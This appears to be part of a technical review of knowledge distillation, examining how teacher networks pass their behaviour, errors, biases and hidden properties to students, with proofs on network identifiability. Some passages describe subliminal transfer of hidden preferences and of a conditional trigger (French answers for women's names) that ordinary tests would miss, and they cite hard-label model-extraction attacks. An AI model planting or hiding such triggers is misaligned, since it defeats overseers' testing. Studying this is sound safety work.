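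The results with the uniform target show why the second control is necessary. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the label-trained control disagreed with one teacher on 4.5% of test images, and the best distilled students disagreed with it on 4.2%. Students trained on the uniform target also disagreed with the teacher on 4.2%, and they were the most accurate of the three groups. On recordings of spoken commands, distillation lowered disagreement from 14.4% to 11.4%. The uniform target alone lowered it to 12.5%, so nearly two thirds of the reduction did not require a teacher.

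The clearest contrast came from TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. The researchers trained one set of ResNet-50 teachers normally and another on images with strong random alterations. The table shows how often the students and controls disagreed with one teacher of each kind. The weight w is the share of the loss that comes from matching the teacher or the uniform target.

| Teacher | Labels only, same initial weights | Uniform target, w = 0.1 | Distilled, w = 0.9 |
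|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3% | 19.0% | 15.1% |
| Augmented | 19.6% | 19.5% | 13.6% |

Distillation from the augmented teacher removed about 30% of the disagreement, while distillation from the ordinary teacher had almost no effect on it. The student's accuracy barely changed in either case, so the reduction isn't a side effect of learning the task better. A uniform target produced the most accurate students with both teachers.

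The loss function explains most of this contrast. At temperature 1, which these experiments used, the gradient for the student's logit zₖ is

sₖ − [(1 − w) · yₖ + w · tₖ]

where sₖ, tₖ and yₖ are the probabilities that the student, the teacher and the correct label give to class k. The student therefore trains towards a blend of the label and the teacher's output. If the teacher's output is almost the same as the label, so is the blend. The ordinary teacher's average loss on its training images was 0.0014, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 99.9% for the correct class. Its students received almost the same targets as the controls. The augmented teacher's average loss was 0.67, which corresponds to about 51%, so its outputs contained far more information that the labels lacked.

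The ordinary teachers' tiny effect is therefore weak evidence about what distillation can do when the teacher's outputs are informative. A higher temperature enlarges the small probabilities of the wrong classes, which might have helped. But when Mason-Williams and colleagues raised the temperature in experiments on ImageNet and a small collection of Shakespeare's text, label agreement fell. On the text, students disagreed with the teacher on 21.4% of characters at temperature 1, 23.0% at temperature 2 and 24.5% at temperature 4, compared with 25.2% for the label-trained control. The Shakespeare teacher was right on only 72% of its training text, however, so its probabilities were already spread out. Stanton and colleagues likewise found that the best temperature depends on the teacher's confidence on the training data. A temperature of 4 suited their very confident ResNet-56 teachers, while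 less confident ResNet-20 teachers could pass on information at lower temperatures.

### Do students favour their teacher's mistakes?

Mason-Williams and colleagues also split the test inputs by whether the teacher had labelled them correctly. With the augmented TinyImageNet teachers, distillation raised agreement on the teacher's errors by about 12 percentage points, far more than on its correct answers. With a small language model trained on Shakespeare, the gains were up to 10 points on errors and just over 2 on correct predictions. The researchers call this negative asymmetric transfer and conclude that distillation passes on mistakes disproportionately.

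However, the students had less room to gain agreement on images the teacher gets right, because the controls already matched the teacher on most of them. The published totals limit how much they could gain. Out of 1,000 TinyImageNet test images, the augmented teacher gets about 639 right and the label-trained control gets 640 right, and the two disagree on 196. If only the teacher is right on x images, then only the control is right on x + 1, since its total is one higher. On the remaining 195 − 2x disagreements, both are wrong but choose different labels. This number can't be negative, so x is at most 97.

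The control therefore disagrees with at most 97 of the teacher's 639 correct answers (15%) and at least 99 of the teacher's 361 errors (27%). If distillation removed the same fraction of disagreements from both groups, agreement would still rise by more percentage points on errors than on correct answers.

This may account for the whole asymmetry. A gain of 12 points on 361 errors is about 43 images. Total disagreement fell by 60 images, which leaves about 17 for the correct answers, a gain of less than 3 points. If x is 55, distillation removed about 31% of the disagreements in both groups. If x is 97, it removed 43% of the disagreements on errors and only 18% of those on correct answers. The totals fit either value, but with 200 classes, two networks that are both wrong will often choose different labels, so x is probably well below 97.

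One result is harder to explain by headroom alone. When Mason-Williams and colleagues widened the student language model from 10% to 100% of the teacher's width, the gain in agreement on correct predictions grew about 2.4-fold, while the gain on errors grew more than fivefold. Wider controls are usually more accurate, which leaves less room for improvement on correct predictions, but it isn't clear that this could produce such a large difference. Reporting the fraction of disagreements removed among correct predictions and among errors would separate the two explanations better than reporting gains in percentage points.

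The loss gradient doesn't answer the question either. It shows that teacher-specific information reaches the student through the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong classes. But the teacher gives wrong classes some probability even when its label is right, so this information can help the student match the teacher's correct answers as well as its errors.

Students can also inherit errors and still improve overall. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) distilled each of six teachers into five small students to recognise which sprays of particles in a collider came from top quarks. The students copied even mistakes that only their own teacher made, which a shared task or a general benefit of soft targets would not explain. Yet all 30 students ranked top-quark sprays above others more accurately than the same networks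 trained without a teacher. Every student of the weakest teacher also outperformed that teacher.

### A planted spelling error

To show directly that a student can learn an error from its teacher, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a small language model as the teacher to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, after replacing every "the" in its training text with "tha". They distilled this teacher into other models and counted how often each model continued "th" with "a" or "e" on prompts from the original text.

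| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Control trained on labels | 106 | 665 |
| Uniform target, w = 0.9 | 127 | 826 |
| Distilled, w = 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| Distilled, w = 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| Distilled, w = 0.9 | 436 | 344 |

At w = 0.9, the student produced "tha" almost as often as its teacher. The controls produced it far less often, presumably as part of words such as "that". Nothing in the original text would lead a model to misspell "the", so the student's extra uses of "tha" must come from the teacher.

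At w = 0.1, the student was no more likely than the control to write "tha". This fits the blended target. Where the teacher gives a high probability to "a" but the correct character is "e", the target favours "e" when w is low and "a" when w is high. A student can therefore learn from a seriously flawed teacher and show no sign of the flaw if the labels have enough weight. The experiment shows that errors can pass to a student, but not that they pass more easily than correct behaviour.

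### Smaller and larger datasets

In most of these experiments, the student trained on as much data as its teacher. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied how much data the student trained on. For each amount, they trained one student on the teacher's outputs and another on labels, with otherwise identical settings.

Distillation helped most when the student had little data. With about 10% of CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained on labels reached 35.4% accuracy, and one distilled from a ResNet-18 teacher reached 60.8%. Label smoothing added only 0.4 points. With the full dataset, distillation added 2.1 points and label smoothing 0.5. Replacing the teacher's probabilities with its hard labels reduced the benefit, especially with little data.

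These results seem to conflict with those of Mason-Williams and colleagues, whose most accurate image classifiers were often trained with a uniform target. But the students in that study had as much data as the teacher, and the ordinary teachers' outputs were almost identical to the labels. Lanzillotta and colleagues tuned the temperature for each dataset, and their teachers had often learned from many more images than the students. The outputs of such a teacher can provide information about the classes that a student can't get from its own data and labels.

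Lanzillotta and colleagues found that students that gained more accuracy from distillation also gained more agreement with the teacher. They see this as revising Stanton and colleagues' finding that closer copying doesn't reliably make students more accurate. But part of the link arises because a student's accuracy limits how often it can agree with the teacher. The CIFAR-100 teacher was about 74% accurate, so a student with 35% accuracy can agree with it on at most 61% of images. At 61% accuracy, the limit rises to about 86%. Agreement with this teacher would probably have risen a good deal even if the student had learned from a different one of similar quality, but the experiment had no swapped-teacher control to measure this.

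The same researchers also tested the opposite case, giving students up to 20 times as much data as the teacher had, using a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with almost six million images. As the data grew, agreement on the training images and on the test images converged to the same value below 100%, even when the student was much larger than the teacher. The researchers hadn't tuned the training settings for this dataset, so better settings might have produced closer copies. Still, the result supports the view that students don't match their teachers fully mainly because of how training works, since a shortage of examples would matter less as the data grew.

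### Following one twin over the other

In *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, Abbasi (2026) ran a distillation experiment with swapped teachers. The classifiers used the timing and size of encrypted packets to recognise which of 102 web services a connection belonged to. For each connection, Abbasi calculated the network's energy score, log Σₖ exp(zₖ), which tends to be higher for familiar inputs. Abbasi measured the similarity between two networks by the rank correlation of their scores, which is 1 if both networks put all the connections in the same order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

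The first two teachers had almost the same accuracy, but teacher A was an ensemble of five networks and teacher B a single wider one. Even an independent student resembled A more, with a correlation of 0.749 compared with 0.707 for B. Averaging had probably made the ensemble's scores more typical of networks in general. This may also help explain why Stanton and colleagues found higher agreement with larger ensembles. To remove this advantage, Abbasi subtracted the independent student's preference from that of the distilled one:

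shift = [r(s, own) − r(s, other)] − [r(d, own) − r(d, other)]

Here r is the rank correlation, s the distilled student and d the independent one. "Own" is the teacher that taught s, and "other" is the one that didn't. A positive shift means distillation moved the student towards its own teacher in particular.

| Student's teacher | Compared with | Temperature | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ensemble) | B | 4 | 0.007 |
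| B (wide network) | A | 4 | 0.026 |
| A | B | 1 | 0.001 |
| B | A | 1 | 0.000 |
| First twin | Second twin | 4 | 0.022 |
| Second twin | First twin | 4 | 0.019 |
| A, hard labels only | B | none | 0.000 |

The twins are two networks from the ensemble with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. Each student agreed more with its own twin than with the other, and this closer agreement must come from what that particular network had learned, since the twins don't differ in size or design. A student of a transformer, a very different kind of network, agreed with its own teacher more than with A by 0.043, though Abbasi tested this on only part of the data.

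These shifts are small. To show how much such preferences vary by chance, Abbasi took pairs of networks from the ensemble and measured the difference between an independent student's correlations with the two networks in each pair. The median difference was 0.006, and 95% of the differences were at most 0.016. Both twin results exceed 0.016, but the 0.007 for teacher A doesn't. The comparison isn't exact, since the shift already subtracts the independent student's preference. Abbasi planned the comparison of A and B before seeing any test results but added the twins afterwards, so the twin result would benefit from a repeat.

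At temperature 1, the students showed no preference for their own teacher. The teachers were about 96% accurate and very confident, so their outputs were nearly identical to hard labels, as with the ordinary TinyImageNet teachers. Temperature 1 had given the highest accuracy when Abbasi tuned the students, while temperature 4 lowered their average score across services by about 1.6 points. Choosing the temperature to maximize accuracy can therefore remove most of what would make a student resemble its own teacher.

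The student that copied A's hard labels had no preference either, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.002. Abbasi concludes that the soft probabilities, not the labels, carry the teacher-specific pattern. But labels from such an accurate teacher differ from the correct ones on only a few percent of inputs, so the student had few of the teacher's errors to copy. A less accurate teacher, or labels on inputs close to the teacher's decision boundary, would better test whether hard labels can pass on a teacher-specific pattern.

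The energy score is also only loosely connected to the boundary. Adding the same number to all the logits for an input changes its energy but not its probabilities or label. A shift of 0.02 shows that the student picked up a trace of one particular teacher, but it doesn't show that the two agree on 2% more labels, or even that their boundaries are closer.

### Why two experiments seem to disagree

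Somepalli and colleagues found that distillation usually brought a student's decision regions closer to its teacher's, while Stanton and colleagues found that it often transfers very little from teacher to student. Both findings can be right because the two groups judged the students against different baselines.

Somepalli and colleagues compared the distilled student with an independent one. Stanton and colleagues compared it with a perfect copy of the teacher and with students of other teachers. In the earlier example, with agreement rates of 85%, 84% and 78%, the distilled student agrees with the teacher 7 points more than the independent one does, but 15 points less than a perfect copy would and only 1 point more than another teacher's student. Distillation therefore looks successful when the baseline is an independent student, but not when it is either of the other two.

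The inputs also differed: Stanton and colleagues used test images, while Somepalli and colleagues used planes through training images. Separately trained networks disagree more on the planes, so agreement has more room to rise there. In the earlier ResNet-18 figures, disagreement was 16% on planes and 4% on test images. Removing a quarter of each would raise agreement by 4 percentage points on the planes but only 1 on the test images.

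## Testing whether planted properties pass to the student

Researchers can also test whether a student copied its teacher or only learned the same task. They give the teacher a property that the student's own training data doesn't teach, such as indifference to colour, and then test the student for it. Mason-Williams and colleagues did this with a spelling error. The controls are again an independent student and a student of another teacher, here one without the property.

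### Colour invariance

Ojha and colleagues ran the broadest set of such tests. In one, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, so that it learned to ignore colour changes. They then distilled it into a ResNet-18 using photographs without these changes. For each of 50,000 validation images, they altered the colours and checked whether a network gave both versions the same label. The teacher did so for 92.5%.

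The experiment compared ordinary distillation with two methods that use the teacher's activations. Contrastive distillation makes the student's late-layer activations resemble the teacher's for the same image and differ from the teacher's for images from other classes. Middle-layer matching makes the student reproduce the activations of one of the teacher's middle layers. The table shows how often each student kept its label.

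| Student's training | Colour-invariant teacher | Ordinary teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Ordinary distillation | 82.1% | 74.0% |
| Contrastive distillation | 79.4% | 71.3% |
| Middle-layer matching | 72.2% | 72.4% |

Ordinary distillation from the colour-invariant teacher raised the score by 10.8 percentage points, about half the gap to the teacher's score. The same method with the ordinary teacher raised it by only 2.8 points, so about three quarters of the gain depended on the teacher's invariance. Both distilled students were 71.0% accurate on ImageNet, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal the difference.

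Matching a middle layer had almost no effect, perhaps because the later layers can still use colour. When Ojha and colleagues matched later layers instead, invariance to colour rose.

A student can learn how its teacher responds to colour changes that the student never saw. Ojha and colleagues argue that matching probabilities pulls the student's whole boundary towards the teacher's, as they prove it does for linear classifiers. A simpler mechanism may also contribute. ImageNet already contains red cars and blue cars, and a teacher that ignores colour gives them similar probabilities, which a student that relies on colour can't easily reproduce.

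### Adversarial examples

Researchers can test whether a student inherits its teacher's weakness to adversarial examples in the same way, without planting it, because they know which images fool the teacher. Ojha and colleagues altered 5,000 photographs to fool a ResNet-50 teacher and kept the roughly 85% that succeeded. These images fooled an independent ResNet-18 44.2% of the time and the distilled ones 48% to 52% of the time. Even the distilled students that were no more accurate than the independent one were fooled more often.

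To test whether distillation makes a student easier to fool with any adversarial example, Ojha and colleagues attacked VGG-11 students of a VGG-19 teacher with images made against an unrelated ResNet-18. These images fooled the independent student 69.0% of the time and the distilled students 70.5% to 70.7%. Images made against the teacher fooled the independent student 62.3% of the time and the distilled students 69.7% to 79.8%. Most of the extra vulnerability was therefore specific to the teacher's adversarial examples. Ojha and colleagues ran this control only on the VGG networks, so there is no similar evidence that the smaller rise for the ResNet pair was specific to its teacher's examples.

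### From transformers to convolutional networks

Much less passed from a transformer to a convolutional student. The table shows the change from an independent ResNet-18 to one trained with ordinary distillation. The last row gives the share of correct answers that follow the shape in images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

| Test | Convolutional teacher | Transformer teacher |
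|---|---|---|
| Same label after a strong colour change | 39.6% → 55.2% | 39.6% → 41.9% |
| Fooled by the teacher's adversarial examples | 44.2% → 52.0% | 21.9% → 21.6% |
| Answers that follow shape | 21% → 26% or 50% | 21% → 20% |

The convolutional teacher in the last row had trained on photographs repainted in the style of artworks, which made it rely on shape 81% of the time. When matching the teacher had a high weight in the loss, its student relied on shape 50% of the time, but the student's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.0% to 61.5%. With a lower weight, the student relied on shape only 26% of the time.

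Ojha and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to the difference in architecture. In the adversarial test, the loss also gave less weight to matching the transformer than to matching the ResNet-50. The lower weight can't be the whole explanation, because a VGG-19 teacher had even less weight and still raised the share of successful attacks on a ResNet-18 from 36.2% to 43.0%. Transformers can also pass properties to other transformers. Distilling a large Swin transformer into a small one raised their agreement on sketches from 51.4% to 56.9%, although both were trained only on photographs.

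### Bias in face classification

Students can pick up harmful properties too. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to classify gender using 4,000 face photographs from each of six racial groups and none from a seventh. The student's 3,850 photographs included 2,000 from the seventh group. They chose this mix so that a student trained without the teacher would be about equally accurate for every group.

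The teacher was more accurate than the independent student on average but relatively poor on the group of faces missing from its training data. Distillation raised the student's accuracy on that group, but by less than it raised overall accuracy, so a roughly fair classifier became less fair. Without a second teacher trained on all seven groups, it isn't clear how much of the unevenness came from this teacher's bias. Ojha and colleagues cite earlier work in which distillation's benefits were uneven across subcategories.

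### Familiar and unseen inputs

In another experiment, Ojha and colleagues planted a skill in a teacher by training it on plain MNIST digits, digits with coloured backgrounds and digits pasted onto pieces of photographs. The students had the teacher's architecture but trained only on plain digits. For each kind of image, the table gives each student's accuracy, followed by its reproducibility score with the teacher on planes through images of that kind.

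| Student's training | Plain digits | Coloured digits | Digits on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 99.1%; 0.911 | 72.9%; 0.416 | 56.1%; 0.469 |
| Ordinary distillation | 98.9%; 0.934 | 91.8%; 0.671 | 67.9%; 0.587 |
| Contrastive distillation | 99.0%; 0.906 | 84.0%; 0.473 | 60.4%; 0.486 |
| Middle-layer matching | 99.1%; 0.932 | 97.1%; 0.798 | 64.1%; 0.654 |

Ordinary distillation raised the score by 0.255 on coloured digits but by only 0.023 on plain digits. The smaller increase could be chance, because Ojha and colleagues averaged over just 50 planes. Someone who tested only plain digits might have concluded that almost nothing had passed from teacher to student.

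A simple bound explains why familiar test images can hide so much. Wherever two students give the same label, either both match the teacher or neither does. So if A(s, t) and A(i, t) are the teacher's agreement with the distilled and the independent student, and D(s, i) is the share of inputs on which the students disagree with each other, then

|A(s, t) − A(i, t)| ≤ D(s, i)

The two students are 98.9% and 99.1% accurate on plain digits, so they can disagree on at most 2.0% of the test images. Their agreement with any teacher can therefore differ by at most 2 points, even if they treat other inputs very differently. On coloured digits, their accuracies imply that they disagree on at least 18.9% of images. A test can detect a planted property only if it includes inputs on which the property changes the student's prediction.

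Part of the contrast arises because there was more disagreement to remove on some sets of digits than on others. Ordinary distillation removed 26% of the disagreement on plain digits, 44% on coloured digits and 22% on digits over photographs, so only the coloured digits stand out by this measure. The students' better accuracy on coloured digits also raises their agreement with any teacher that reads those digits well. A second teacher trained only on plain digits would have strengthened the experiment by showing how much distillation helps with coloured digits when the teacher has no special skill with them.

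The same pattern appeared with ordinary photographs. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on four collections that share five kinds of object, then distilled it into a student using only three of them. That student classified the fourth with 71.8% accuracy, compared with 54.3% for an independent student. On the other three, the two students' accuracies differed by at most 1.2 points.

### Memorised labels

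An independent student can still read most coloured digits because it has learned from plain ones. Behrens and Zdeborová removed this overlap in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (2025) by giving the teacher random labels to memorise. They scattered points on a plane, assigned each to one of three classes at random, and trained a small network until it reproduced every label. They then trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for 60% of the points. The student gave the correct label for about 50% of the remaining points, compared with about 30% for a student trained on the labels alone, which is close to the one third expected from guessing. The extra correct answers must have come from the teacher's probabilities, since nothing else connects the two sets of points.

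They also tested addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to zero at 113. Some teachers had memorised their training examples without learning the rule. With enough examples and a temperature of 10, students of these teachers correctly answered sums that the teacher had memorised but the students had never seen. They did no better than the teacher on sums outside the teacher's training set. At a temperature of 0.1, the teacher's outputs were close to plain labels, and a student with enough examples learned the actual rule, so it was better at addition than the high-temperature students but matched the teacher less closely.

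### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, removed the task from the student's training altogether. They used a small network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify MNIST digits through the first ten. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times. On average the students classified 55.3% of test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing, and individual results ranged from 26% to 76%.

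The auxiliary outputs carry information about digits because they depend on the same hidden layers as the digit outputs. Learning to classify digits changed the teacher's hidden layers, and so changed its auxiliary outputs. To match those outputs, the student has to change its own hidden layers.

Cloud and colleagues proved that, with shared initial weights, a small enough step of this kind can't move the student away from the teacher. The argument is short if the student minimises the squared difference between outputs. Suppose training changed the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. On a noise image, this shifts the auxiliary outputs by about Jδ, where the matrix J gives the rate at which each output changes with each weight. The student's first step is then ηJᵀJδ, where η is a small positive number, and its overlap with the teacher's own change is

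δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

This holds for any input, but only for the first step. Over all of training, Kitkana and Arora found that the student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit classification on 78% of steps. The average cosine was only 0.0075, but the effect accumulated.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran the main control, which tested whether the student must share the teacher's initial weights. Their student reached 75.2% accuracy with shared weights but only 9.5% with different ones, about the same as the 8.4% of a network with no distillation. They also found that noise images passed on more of the skill than real digits did, which they attribute to noise activating a wider range of patterns in the hidden layers.

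However, *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) showed that the hidden layers don't need to start from the same weights. With enough auxiliary outputs, students with new initial weights in both hidden layers still learned to classify digits. Students with one layer more or fewer learned too, as did a convolutional student. The weights that turn hidden activations into outputs mattered more. When the researchers replaced those for the digit outputs, the student's accuracy stayed at chance. Distillation never trains these weights, so they have to suit the teacher's hidden activations from the start. This probably explains the 9.5% result, since a completely new initialisation also changes the output weights. A student can therefore fail the test even if its hidden layers have become much like the teacher's.

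Language models show a related effect. Li and colleagues used a model with a hidden preference for cats to generate sequences of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the cat in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a copy trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

Shared initial weights aren't strictly necessary here either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that preferences for animals could pass between small language models with different initial weights, training data, sizes or architectures, though the effect was usually much weaker. Among students that gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, but 0.8 points when their initial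 weights and the order of their training data differed.

### Equal scores, different students

Kitkana and Arora also produced two groups of students that matched the teacher equally well on the distillation inputs but differed sharply in how well they classified digits. For one group, they removed the part of each training step that would have improved digit classification. This lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 10.1%, yet the loss on the noise images followed almost exactly the same curve. Both groups would therefore score as equally similar to the teacher on the auxiliary outputs for noise, even though only one could recognise digits.

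Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found a similar case in a language model. They planted an arbitrary function, a tiny random network that turns four numbers into four others. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it, and its answers then explained 92% of the variation in the correct outputs. The student trained on the teacher's word probabilities for unrelated text, with digits and task-related words removed. Its answers explained 38% of the variation, compared with 27% for the best linear formula. The answers of a student trained on the same text without the probabilities explained none of the variation.

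*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) concluded that this kind of transfer in language models amounts to passing on a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activations. Dubiński and colleagues therefore optimised a steering vector directly for the task and compared the steered model with the student. On new inputs like those in the teacher's training set, the steered model reached 39% and the student 38%. On unfamiliar kinds of input, the steered model fell to 11% and the student to 29%. The first test alone would have suggested that a steering vector could account for everything the student had learned.

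### Properties that nobody planted

If a planted property passes to a student, that shows that a certain kind of information can pass, but not how much of the teacher's other behaviour passes with it. Researchers choose properties that they can name, plant and measure, and often plant them strongly, so a student that picks up eight out of ten such properties has not necessarily picked up 80% of its teacher's peculiarities.

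Not all planted properties pass easily. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) examined teachers trained to resist misleading cues in text and images, and found that distillation generally weakened this resistance. Even when a student's overall resistance stayed about the same, its resistance to particular cues could change a lot.

A planted property can also have side effects that researchers miss if they test only for the property itself. Abbasi gave some teachers an extra input that partly revealed the correct class during training, then distilled them into students that never received it. These students classified web traffic as well as students whose teachers had no extra input, but were slightly more overconfident. They were also slightly better at recognising unfamiliar traffic, although Abbasi had predicted they would be worse.

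Some properties appear only under a particular condition. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number sequences the teacher generated. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none of the prompts with a man's name or no name. A tester who didn't know about the trigger and used only prompts without women's names would have missed the behavior.

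## Proofs and limits of proof

Tests cover only the inputs researchers try, so they can miss a hidden trigger or an isolated region that is assigned the wrong class. A proof can cover every input in a stated set, but only if its assumptions hold. When the proof compares a student network with its teacher, those assumptions concern the form of the networks, how exactly the student matches the teacher, and on which inputs it matches.

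### Three points that fix a linear student

Linear classifiers with two classes allow the strongest conclusion. Ojha and colleagues showed that a student matching the teacher's scores at enough points must be identical to the teacher. Suppose the teacher's score is

2x₁ − x₂ + 1

and its sign decides the label. At the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the scores are 1, 3 and −1. A student with the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b reproduces them only if

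b = 1, w₁ + b = 3 and 2w₂ + b = −1

The only solution is w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and b = 1, which are the teacher's parameters. Training on three points is therefore enough for the student to agree with the teacher on the whole plane.

The labels at these points (positive, positive, negative) determine much less. The score x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 equals 0.5, 1.5 and −1.5 there, so it gives the same three labels. But at (3, 5) it equals −1.5, while the teacher's score is 2, so the labels differ.

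The three points must not lie on a line. If all of them had x₂ = 0, w₂ could take any value. The same problem arises with photographs when a pixel is black in every training image, because its weight could then take any value. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes this freedom in deep networks. Changing the first-layer weights in a direction that the data never cover doesn't affect the outputs on those data, but it can change the outputs on other inputs.

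The proof also requires the student to match the teacher's scores exactly. Suppose the student's score is 0.1 too low at (0, 0), 0.1 too high at (1, 0) and correct at (0, 2). Its score is 2.2x₁ − 0.95x₂ + 0.9. At x₁ = 0, the boundaries differ by about 0.05 in x₂, but at x₁ = 10, they differ by about 3. A student that nearly matches its teacher on the training data can therefore be far off elsewhere, even when both are linear.

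The position of the points matters more when the teacher's outputs are noisy. In *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) analysed a linear student that learns from labels drawn at random according to the teacher's probabilities. A point to which the teacher gives probability p contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 on the boundary and about 0.01 where p = 0.99, so points near the boundary help the student more. If the student learns from the exact probabilities, there is no noise to average out, and the points' distance from the boundary doesn't matter.

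### Why finitely many outputs don't fix a deep network

Many deep networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). No finite set of test inputs can identify every such network, even if the tester sees the exact outputs. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) proves this with a small bump made from three hidden units:

h(x) = ReLU(x − c + ε) − 2 · ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − ε)

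The bump has height ε at x = c and is zero at every x more than ε from c. For any finite list of test inputs, we can place c between them and make ε small enough that the bump is zero at all of them. Two bumps with different values of ε, both this small, then give identical outputs on the list but differ at c.

Such a bump can also change a label. If the test inputs are 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, a bump with c = 0.55 and ε = 0.02 is zero at all of them. Adding 100 times this bump to a logit raises it by 2 at x = 0.55, which is enough to change the highest-scoring class. A large random test can still put an upper bound on how often such differences occur on similar inputs, but it can't rule them out.

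Stronger guarantees are possible if the tester knows the teacher before choosing the test inputs. *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) considers networks with one hidden layer whose function no network with fewer units could compute. For any such ReLU network, one can construct a finite set of points that distinguishes it from every other network with the same number of units. The points depend on the network, so this doesn't contradict the bump argument, which fixes the points first. The result also depends on the size limit, because a student with three extra units could add a bump wherever nobody had tested.

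However, the same paper constructs finite samples from which one can recover networks with smooth units, such as the logistic sigmoid. The outputs of these networks are analytic functions, which can't change in one small interval while staying the same everywhere else, so they have no equivalent of the isolated bump.

### What equal labels leave open

Now suppose that two classifiers with two classes give the same label to every possible input. Let gₜ(x) and gₛ(x) be the differences between the two logits of the teacher and of the student. These differences have the same sign everywhere, so away from the boundary

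gₛ(x) = c(x) · gₜ(x), with c(x) > 0

The multiplier c(x) can vary between inputs. For example, (1 + x₁²)(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) has the same sign as the earlier teacher's score at every point, but gives much greater confidence where x₁ is large.

With more than two classes, networks that give equal labels can still differ in the same way, and they can also score the other classes differently. If both networks label a picture "cat", one may rank fox second and the other dog. Equal probabilities are much more restrictive, since the logits can then differ only by a number added to all of them, which may again vary with the input.

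Restricting the form of the networks limits how much their scores can differ when their decision regions are the same. If two linear classifiers have the same decision regions, their scores can differ only by a constant positive factor, as 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 and 4x₁ − 2x₂ + 2 do. For deep networks, one first has to know which changes to the weights leave the function itself unchanged.

### Different weights, same function

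Two kinds of change to the weights of any ReLU network leave its function the same. One is to reorder the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections. A layer of 64 units has 64! orders, or about 10⁸⁹. The other is to multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. For instance, a unit that computes ReLU(2x − 4) and has an outgoing weight of 3 contributes the same amount at every x as a unit that computes ReLU(6x − 12) and has an outgoing weight of 1. At x = 5, both contribute 18.

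Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, proved that reordering and rescaling units are the only changes that preserve the function of every network in an architecture whose layers never get wider from input to output. For each such architecture, they constructed a network whose function determines its weights up to these changes. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extended this to every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. They found that the networks with this property include an open set, so one can change all the weights of a network in that set slightly without losing the property.

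Their result also gives the number of independent ways the function can vary, which is the number of weights and constants minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit's scale is arbitrary. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 79,510 weights and constants, so its function can vary in 79,410 independent ways.

Individual networks can have further symmetries. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) showed that such networks aren't just isolated exceptions, since they fill a positive volume in the space of possible weights. Consider two small networks, each with one unit in each of two hidden layers:

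A(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1)

B(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x + 0.5) − 1.5)

Networks A and B both output x − 1 when x is greater than 1 and zero otherwise. The first unit switches on at x = 0 in A and at x = −0.5 in B, but the later unit is off at both points, so this difference doesn't affect the output. Reordering and rescaling units cannot turn A into B. Grillo and Montúfar constructed an open set of networks whose parameters can also differ in ways beyond reordering and rescaling without changing the function, even though no unit can be removed.

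A student can therefore compute the same function as its teacher with very different weights, which also complicates comparisons of their internal activations.

### Recovering a network from its labels

Labels alone can nevertheless determine some ReLU networks almost completely. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gave the first method that in theory recovers a functionally equivalent network from labels. According to *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024), that method needed only a polynomial number of queries but took exponential time, and it had worked only on two-class networks with up to four hidden units. The later paper gives a method that needs only polynomial queries and polynomial time.

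This result requires a ReLU network and the freedom to choose which inputs are labelled. Canales-Martínez and Santos (2025), in *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, also mention that the architecture must be "contractive", meaning that its layers become narrower. In deeper networks, the useful inputs can become exponentially hard to find, so the work required isn't always polynomial. The order and scale of the hidden units and the overall scale of the logits can't be determined from labels.

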